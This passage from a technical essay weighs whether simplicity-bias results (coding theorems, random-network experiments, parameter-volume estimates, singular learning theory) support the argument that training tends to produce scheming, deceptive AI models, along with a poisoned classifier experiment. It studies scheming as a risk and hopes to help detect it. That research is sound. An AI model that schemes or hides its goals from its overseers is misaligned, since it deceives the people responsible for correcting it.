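Vitányi is right that the theorem does not justify these estimates, and Zenil largely concedes this. The shortcomings of compression programs don't make the tallies more accurate either. But for very short programs, we can check without the theorem whether strings with more programs also have shorter ones. Leyva-Acosta and colleagues recorded both the number of programs and the shortest program they found for each string. Ranking strings by these two measures gives a correlation of 0.99 overall and about 0.92 among strings of the same length, so on that one machine the two orders were nearly the same, even for strings of six bits or fewer.

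### A bound for maps that are not universal

Many processes turn inputs into outputs but cannot run arbitrary programs. An RNA molecule, for example, is a chain of four kinds of building block, and their sequence determines how the chain folds. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) derived a weaker coding theorem for such processes in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*.

Suppose a map has finitely many inputs, and let P(x) be the share of them that produce the output x. A program that contains the map can compute all the outputs and their shares, and then assign each output a codeword of about -log2 P(x) bits. This is easier than in Levin's theorem, because the program can finish computing the shares before it assigns any codewords. If the map has a short description, K(x) is at most -log2 P(x) plus a small constant, so an output that a large share of the inputs produce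 must be simple.

To apply this to real data, Dingle and colleagues replace K(x) with an estimate K̃(x), based on the number of distinct patterns that a compression algorithm finds in x. The bound becomes

P(x) ≤ 2^(-aK̃(x)-b),

where a and b depend on the map but not on x. This step is an assumption, which they tested on several maps.

| Map | What the output describes | a | b | Share of outputs that take up half the inputs |
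|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA sequences of 55 building blocks | Which parts of the chain bond | 0.32 | 3.2 | Below 0.1% |
| Equations for a biological clock, with 15 adjustable parameters | Rises and falls of a concentration over 50 time steps | 0.31 | 1.0 | 2% |
| A model of random price movements | Whether the price is above or below a threshold at 40 time steps | 0.60 | -4.38 | 0.6% |
| Rules for drawing plants | The branching of the plant | 0.13 | 2.41 | 3% |

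In all four, the highest probability at each level of complexity falls roughly exponentially as K̃ rises. They predicted the constant *a* in the bound from the number of possible outputs and the highest value of K̃, rather than fitting it afterwards.

The values of a are small because they correct for a compression estimate, K̃, that is too large. They do not mean that complexity has only a weak effect. There are about 10^13 possible RNA structures, so about 43 bits are enough to number them all. A slope of 0.32 implies that the highest K̃ is about 135 bits, roughly three times as many.

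The map has to be simple for its common outputs to tend to be simple. Dingle and colleagues also tried a map that multiplies a 32-bit input by a table of 1,024 random plus and minus signs and records only whether each of the 32 results is negative. More than half of the inputs produced fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but these common outputs were no simpler than the rest, because the details of the table determined which outputs were common. The bias toward simple outputs returned when each row of the table was a shifted copy of one simple row. The bound can also fail if many outputs resemble the digits of π, which a short program can compute but a compression algorithm can't shorten.

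### Simple outputs can be rare

The bound is only an upper limit. On a universal machine, an output with a short program is also common, because the program leaves room for padding. Other maps may have no way to use the short description. A map that merely copies its input produces a row of zeros from only one input, however simple that row is. (This map has too few inputs per output to satisfy the conditions of Dingle and colleagues, but it shows why a short description guarantees nothing.)

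An output's probability is usually fairly close to the bound if we get the output by choosing an input at random, but usually far below it if we choose from a list of all the outputs. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) argues that we should expect rare simple outputs by default, and that the bound has little predictive value for them.

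*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) found that outputs with probabilities far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs. Most inputs are complex, so these outputs have little total probability. But a simple output can be among them and so be very rare. If training resembled such an input-output map, a schemer's short description would not show that training is likely to produce a schemer.

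Later work has mostly added new kinds of examples. *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems* (2024) studies the logistic map, a one-line formula that can generate regular or chaotic sequences. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (2025) adapts the bound to changes from one biological form to another, using the complexity of the new form given the old one.

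*How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly* (2026) tests the bound on shapes that assemble from blocks according to random rules. In two and three dimensions, and for three measures of complexity, the highest probability again falls roughly exponentially as complexity increases. The authors drew the bound as straight lines on a logarithmic scale, placed so that no data point lies above them. The data therefore could not have violated the bound, and the evidence for it is that the lines fit the highest points well.

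### How large are the constants?

Soler-Toscano and colleagues also used their tallies to estimate the constant in the invariance theorem, which limits how much K can change between machines. For the 1,832 strings that four-state and five-state machines both print, the two estimates of K differ by at most about 5 bits. For the most frequent quarter, the largest difference is 2.8 bits.

These figures are far below the hundreds or thousands of bits that others expect for the constant between practical languages, but are consistent with that range. The constant has to cover every possible string, so the largest difference in a sample is only a lower bound on it. None of the estimates from four-state machines exceeds 30 bits, so strings this simple could hardly show a difference near 500 bits, even if that were the true constant.

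IMP2 gives a better idea of how long an interpreter would be. A program in this language begins with the number of its source code in a list of all valid source codes, written in a form that marks its own end. Leyva-Acosta and colleagues give a five-line example that computes 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Its number has 90 decimal digits and takes about 600 bits in this form. The loop alone would take about 150 bits. An interpreter for another language would normally be much longer than this program, but the tally stopped at 40 bits.

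The tallies therefore compare machines only on programs too short to contain an interpreter, and the invariance theorem relies on interpreters. Nobody can run all 2^600 strings of 600 bits to extend the comparison, so an upper limit on the theorem's constant still has to come from the lengths of actual interpreters.

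## Whether neural network parameters count like programs

Belrose rejects the comparison between training and random programs. In the comments on her essay with Pope, she wrote that deep learning adjusts the parameters of one arithmetic circuit with a fixed structure, size and running time, rather than searching over Turing machines or circuits of varying lengths. In her view, results about universal machines therefore do not apply.

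Hubinger replied that one can easily restrict the count to algorithms of a fixed size, and that he usually does. Belrose asked him for an example. Counting tapes is one example, since every tape has the same length and a short program leaves most of its tape free. We can also fix the running time by stopping every program after the same number of steps. A network's fixed size therefore doesn't in itself rule out the comparison with programs, which depends on whether a simple function leaves many parameters free, as a short program leaves many bits free.

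Hubinger would be happy to count in the parameter space of real networks, but he doesn't think anyone understands it well enough yet. Another comment suggested weighting each region of parameter space by the probability that a network's random initial parameters land there. The counterpart of m(x) is then the probability that a randomly initialised network computes a given function. This weighting does not rely on the principle of indifference, because developers actually draw the initial parameters from this distribution. But training then changes the parameters, and it may change how probable each function is.

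### Random networks with seven inputs

Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis measured such probabilities in 2018. They drew the parameters of small networks at random and recorded which function each network computed, where each function mapped a few bits to yes or no. The highest probability a function could have fell exponentially with its complexity, as in the bound that Camargo and Louis had helped derive for input-output maps. But they could not vary the networks' preference for simple functions much, so they could not rule out that some other property made networks generalise.

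Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, found a way to vary it. They used networks with seven input bits and ten layers of 40 units. Such a network gives a one-bit answer for each of the 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 possible functions. They estimated a function's complexity by compressing its list of answers.

Each unit in a network adds up its inputs and applies a fixed curve, called the activation function, to the sum. Mingard and colleagues used tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends. They drew the weights from a bell curve, sampling 100 million random networks for each width, and found that a wider bell curve makes complex functions more common. They also trained networks on 64 of the 128 answers until they got all 64 right, then tested them on the other 64. About 2^64 functions fit the training answers perfectly.

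| | Narrow bell curve (standard deviation 1) | Wide bell curve (standard deviation 8) | Random choice among all functions that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity of a random function | All levels about equally likely | Almost always high | Almost always high |
| Function that training usually finds | Simpler than the target | More complex than the target | No training |
| Errors on new inputs, for simple targets | Few | Many more | No better than chance |

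For very complex targets, all three do badly.

Even with the wide bell curve, Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. This bias is too weak to offset the number of functions, which doubles with each additional bit of complexity. With the narrow curve, the probability of a single function roughly halves with each bit, so the two effects cancel.

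They also tested whether training preserves these proportions. They multiplied the probability of each level of complexity in random networks by the chance that a function at that level gets every training answer right, which they calculated from only the five most accurate functions at each level. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs gets 64 random training examples right with a probability of about one in 850. The result closely matched the complexities of the functions that gradient descent found over 1,000 initial draws and training sets, for both bell curves. On this small problem, training behaved much like drawing random networks and keeping those that fit.

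Mingard and colleagues found similar but less direct evidence in larger networks, for which they could not calculate the full prediction. They trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and on 5,000 small photographs. Widening the bell curve or adding layers made the networks generalise worse, and in the digit networks a wider curve also made random functions more complex. The researchers suspect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from preferences that the training procedure adds.

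### When the number of functions matters again

Suppose there are 2^K functions of complexity K, and each has a probability proportional to 2^(-αK). Their total probability is then proportional to 2^((1-α)K). If α is 1, every level of complexity has the same total probability. If α is 0.9, the functions of complexity 120 are together 2^10 times as probable as those of complexity 20, even though each one is far less probable.

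The value of α affects the argument for scheming. In the earlier example there were 2^200 deceptive objectives, most of them about 1,200 bits long and the simplest 1,020. If the aligned objective takes 1,000 bits and α is 1, as on a universal machine, the aligned objective is about as probable as all the deceptive ones combined. If α were 1/2, the aligned objective would have a weight of 2^(-500), and the deceptive objectives a combined weight of about 2^200 times 2^(-600), or 2^(-400). Deception would then be about 2^100 times as probable as alignment, even though every deceptive objective is longer than the aligned one.

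Counting would then be an argument in its own right, which it is not on a universal machine. The experiment with seven inputs is evidence against a low α, because the network with the weaker preference for simplicity generalised badly. Carlsmith's limit of 50 bits matters only if probability falls steeply with length, so the experiment is relevant to that limit too. But Mingard and colleagues measured the slope for lists of 128 answers. Nobody has measured it for goals, and a network's slope could be steep for one and shallow for the other.

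### Volumes around trained networks

Random sampling cannot find a trained language model because the probability of drawing one is too small. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) instead starts from the trained network and measures how much its parameters can change without changing what it does.

Researchers pick a random direction in parameter space and search for the distance at which the network's predictions differ noticeably from the original ones. They repeat this for many directions and combine the distances into a volume. They weight the volume by the distribution of initial parameters because in some directions the predictions never change noticeably, however far one goes. In a set of images of handwritten digits, for instance, several pixels were never used, so the weights connected to them were padding that could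 take any value.

The estimated probability for Pythia 31M, a small language model, is one in 10^360,000,000, which corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits. Storing the model's 31 million parameters at 32 bits each takes only about 1 billion bits, so the estimate is no guide to the length of the shortest program for the model.

The method also tends to greatly underestimate volumes. Volume depends on distance raised to the power of the number of parameters. In Scherlis and Belrose's smallest network, which has 4,810 parameters, a direction that is 1% longer than another adds about 6 × 10^20 times as much to the volume. A few very long directions can therefore contain almost all the volume, and a random sample will probably miss them. They reduce the problem by sampling more often along directions that the training software has identified as flat. This raises the estimates greatly, but they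 don't know how close the results are to the true volumes. Large overestimates are very unlikely, since the chance of being too high by a factor of 10^m is at most one in 10^m.

Scherlis and Belrose's most relevant comparison uses two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters each. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by also rewarding it for errors on a separate set of images. Both did well on the ordinary training data, but the poisoned network generalised worse. It had the larger volume for much of training and the smaller one by the end. The order reversed at around 30,000 steps, when its results on the separate set and on other new images also began to differ strongly. The networks differed in volume even when they measured it on ordinary training images, where the two behaved alike.

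They regard this as broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis, which holds that training tends to find functions that take up more of parameter space. They reject the strongest version, in which training draws networks exactly as Bayes' rule would. For two regions A and B that both fit the training data, they separate two factors:

odds of A against B = (initial probability of A / initial probability of B) × (average boost for A / average boost for B).

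The boost is the factor by which training makes a point in parameter space more probable than it was in the initial draw. In the version of the hypothesis that Scherlis and Belrose find plausible, a region's initial probability matters more than its boost. If A contains the schemers and B the non-schemers, a count of parameters compares only their initial probabilities. The boosts depend on the training method. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that methods such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each parameter, partly undo the advantage of large regions. This could explain why such methods often generalise worse than plain gradient descent.

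### The architecture takes the place of the universal machine

Not all networks are biased toward simple functions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random parameters for many network designs and measured the complexity of the resulting functions by how rapidly they oscillate, the degree of polynomial needed to represent them, and how well their outputs compress. The three measures largely agreed.

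| Design choice | Effect on the complexity of random functions |
|---|---|
| ReLU activation, which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero | Low at every depth and weight size tested |
| Tanh, sine or Gaussian activation | Rises sharply with depth and weight size |
| More units per layer | None |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer | Removes the effect of weight size |
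| Residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it | Lower |
| Multiplying signals with one another | Higher |

They also built a network with no preference for slowly varying functions. It adds up waves of fixed frequencies, and its parameters set the strength of each. With random parameters, its output looks like white noise. Gradient descent can fit it to training data, but it generalises so badly that it is practically useless.

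This network helps separate the effect of the design from that of gradient descent. Earlier researchers drew random parameters until a network fitted its training data, and found that on simple tasks such networks generalised about as well as trained ones. Teney and colleagues could reproduce this result with a different loss function but not with the network of waves. In these experiments, good generalisation came from the way the design maps parameters to functions.

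A preference for simplicity can also make networks worse at handling new inputs. In one test, which had three versions, the network had to decide whether a sum of whole numbers, divided by a fixed number, left a small remainder. ReLU networks learned the easiest version, but on the harder ones they could fit the training data perfectly and still fail on new inputs. Some networks with other activations learned all three versions once the researchers had tuned the size of the signals. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained the activation functions too. For image classification, the best ones were nearly identical to those already in use, but on several other tasks the best ones biased networks toward more complex functions.

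*Neural Redshift* also reports an experiment in which a network's design determined which of two rules it learned. Each training image showed a handwritten digit next to a coloured band, and either was enough to predict the label. Networks with a strong preference for simplicity relied on the colour. Networks relied most on the digit at an intermediate setting. Both rules fit the training data equally well, as may also be true of a schemer and a non-schemer.

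A network's design affects which functions are likely, much as the choice of universal machine affects which outputs are likely. By the invariance theorem, changing the machine changes the odds between any two outputs by at most a fixed factor. No such theorem limits the effect of changing a network's activation function or weight size. Such a change can alter how steeply probability falls with complexity, so its effect grows as functions become more complex.

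Large language models combine components that favour simple outputs with components that favour complex ones. Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences from randomly initialised copies of GPT-2, an early language model, and found that the sequences compressed well. Replacing the activation function with tanh or sine made the sequences more complex. GPT-2 is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, but the experiment tested it only before training.

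### Half of a coding theorem

For universal machines, the easier half of the coding theorem to prove is that an output with a short program is probable, because padding the short program with unused bits gives many longer programs with the same output. For neural networks, this half is harder to prove than the other.

The other half carries over easily if we round the parameters and use a finite set of inputs. The bound for input-output maps then applies, so a function that is common among random networks has a short program, up to the length of a description of the network and the distribution of its initial parameters. But a simplicity argument for scheming requires the converse, since its premise is that a schemer has a short program and its conclusion is that training is likely to find that schemer.

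Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, works towards that converse. He starts with programs of a fixed length, all equally probable, that run with limited time and memory. This is in effect the example that Belrose had asked for. Short programs again have more weight because of padding. A learner that updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule will have a total prediction error of at most the error of any chosen program in the set, plus the length of that program. (The errors are in bits.)

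He then replaces the programs with networks whose parameters are equally likely to lie anywhere in a bounded region. Program length becomes -log2 of the share of the region in which networks give nearly the same predictions as a chosen network on every possible input. If that share is 2^(-1000), the learner's total error exceeds the chosen network's by at most 1,000 bits, plus a small amount because the predictions are only nearly the same. The bound holds even if the inputs change after training, but like the bounds for universal priors, it does not limit when the errors occur. It also assumes a learner that follows Bayes' rule exactly, which gradient descent does at best approximately.

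Bushnaq's bound shows that functions with a large volume are easy to learn, but it doesn't show that functions with short programs have a large volume. He states two conjectures that would connect the two:

- Programs predict nearly as well as networks. He expects something like this to be true, because a program can simulate a network.
- Networks predict nearly as well as programs. This is probably false for networks in general, but it might hold for designs that can simulate a computer with limited memory, such as transformers that write out intermediate steps.

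He tried but failed to prove the second conjecture for such transformers. The difficulty is padding. Suppose a network stores each bit of a program in one unit. A short program leaves many units unused, and the proof needs their parameters to be able to take any value without affecting the result. A ReLU unit can be switched off by a very negative bias, the constant it adds to its inputs, and its other weights can then take almost any value. But the bias must stay very negative, and a large enough weight can switch the unit on again.

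Each unused unit therefore reduces the volume, unlike an unused bit on a tape. In Bushnaq's attempts, the program's length ended up multiplied by a factor greater than 1. If that factor were 1.2, a 1,000-bit program would be guaranteed only a share of 2^(-1200), apart from the overhead of simulating the computer. That guarantee is too weak to show that a 1,000-bit schemer is more probable than a 1,100-bit non-schemer.

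### Programs with small errors

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, studies the volume of parameter settings around a solution that fit the data almost as well. If the loss may exceed its minimum by at most c, this volume shrinks roughly like c^λ as c approaches zero. The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient. It is N/2 when the loss rises with the square of the distance in all N directions, and smaller when some directions are flat. Solutions with a small λ therefore have a larger volume of low-loss settings around them.

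*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) applies the theory to Turing machines. It lets the universal machine misread each entry in a program's table of instructions with some probability. These probabilities can vary continuously, so an ordinary program becomes a point in a continuous space, much like a setting of a network's parameters. One example is a small machine that checks whether a string contains the letter A. Its space has 30 dimensions, and on the six shortest inputs, a small change makes a noticeable difference in only four of those dimensions, while in the other 26 the effect is zero to second order.

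Two machines can give the same answers and still have different learning coefficients. With n examples, a Bayesian learner comes to favour the neighbourhood of the machine with the smaller coefficient by a factor of about n raised to the difference between the coefficients. If the difference is 2, the factor is about 10^12 after a million examples. Data can change these odds because the learner is comparing whole neighbourhoods, and the slightly altered programs around each machine make different predictions. This is consistent with the earlier result that data cannot change the odds between two individual programs that predict the same thing.

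If the same holds for networks, more training data could change the odds between a schemer and a non-schemer even while both behave perfectly. The theory does not indicate which would become more likely, and it may not be the one with the shorter program. Murfet and Troiani show that machines that correct their own errors have more flat directions, and error correction usually requires additional instructions.

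The result assumes a fixed number of states and symbols, a fixed number of steps, and a finite set of inputs. The geometry also depends on the universal machine and on how the errors enter. Most importantly, the formula describes the limit of unlimited data, and Murfet and Troiani expect the terms it leaves out to matter for programs. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* goes further and denies that the theory explains why neural networks generalise. One reason for doubt is that a formula for the limit does not show which functions a particular network design makes common. The experiments on random networks measure this directly.

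### Is the bound empty?

Carlsmith suspects that the theoretical link between probability and simplicity is nearly vacuous. For any distribution over parameters, we can build a code that gives short codewords to whatever the distribution makes probable. Probable functions are then "simple" by construction, and we learn nothing about the distribution by calling them simple. He finds the experiments with compression more substantive.

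His objection is right about codes built from the distribution. Under such a code, the networks with narrow and wide bell curves would both favour simple functions perfectly, because each would have its own definition of "simple". A compression algorithm doesn't depend on either network, so it can show that one favours simple functions less than the other. It can also show that a network doesn't favour them at all, as with the one that adds up waves.

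The coding theorem lies between these cases. It uses one measure, K, for all distributions, and its bound includes the length of the distribution's description. The bound is therefore informative when the description of the network is much shorter than the functions it computes. In the experiment with seven inputs, the description is longer. Any function there has a program of about 128 bits that lists the answers, while a program describing a ten-layer network and its random weights would take hundreds of bits in most languages. The theorem is thus consistent with every one of those functions being as complex as possible, and the evidence of a preference for simplicity comes entirely from the measurements.

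For a large model, the description of the network is relatively short, so the theorem implies that a function that random networks compute with a probability of 2^(-1,000,000) must have a program of about a million bits. But an error of hundreds of bits would still exceed the 50-bit advantage that Carlsmith estimates for schemers.

### The regions nobody has measured

None of these methods has measured how much of a large model's parameter space belongs to schemers and how much to non-schemers. A hundred million random draws can only detect functions with a probability of more than about one in a hundred million, and a capable model of either kind is far less likely than that.

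Measuring the volume around a trained model doesn't solve the problem, because each class contains many separate regions. For example, reordering the units in a layer gives distant parameters that compute the same function. Schemers with different goals would occupy additional regions. Even for a single region, the estimates can be wrong by millions of orders of magnitude, while an advantage of 50 bits is only about 15 orders of magnitude.

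The poisoned image classifier is the closest existing comparison to a schemer, since it matched the normal one on ordinary training images and differed elsewhere. If schemers resembled it, they would take up less volume than non-schemers. But the poisoned network had to learn errors on particular images, which takes many bits. A schemer might need only a simple goal and the general planning ability that non-schemers also have. Hubinger expects deception for this reason, so the experiment is only weak evidence against his view.

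Scherlis and Belrose hope that better estimates will eventually help detect scheming. To test this, researchers would need models that scheme and similar models that do not. They would also have to choose inputs for comparing them. If they used only inputs on which a schemer behaves well, the measured region could include non-schemers too.
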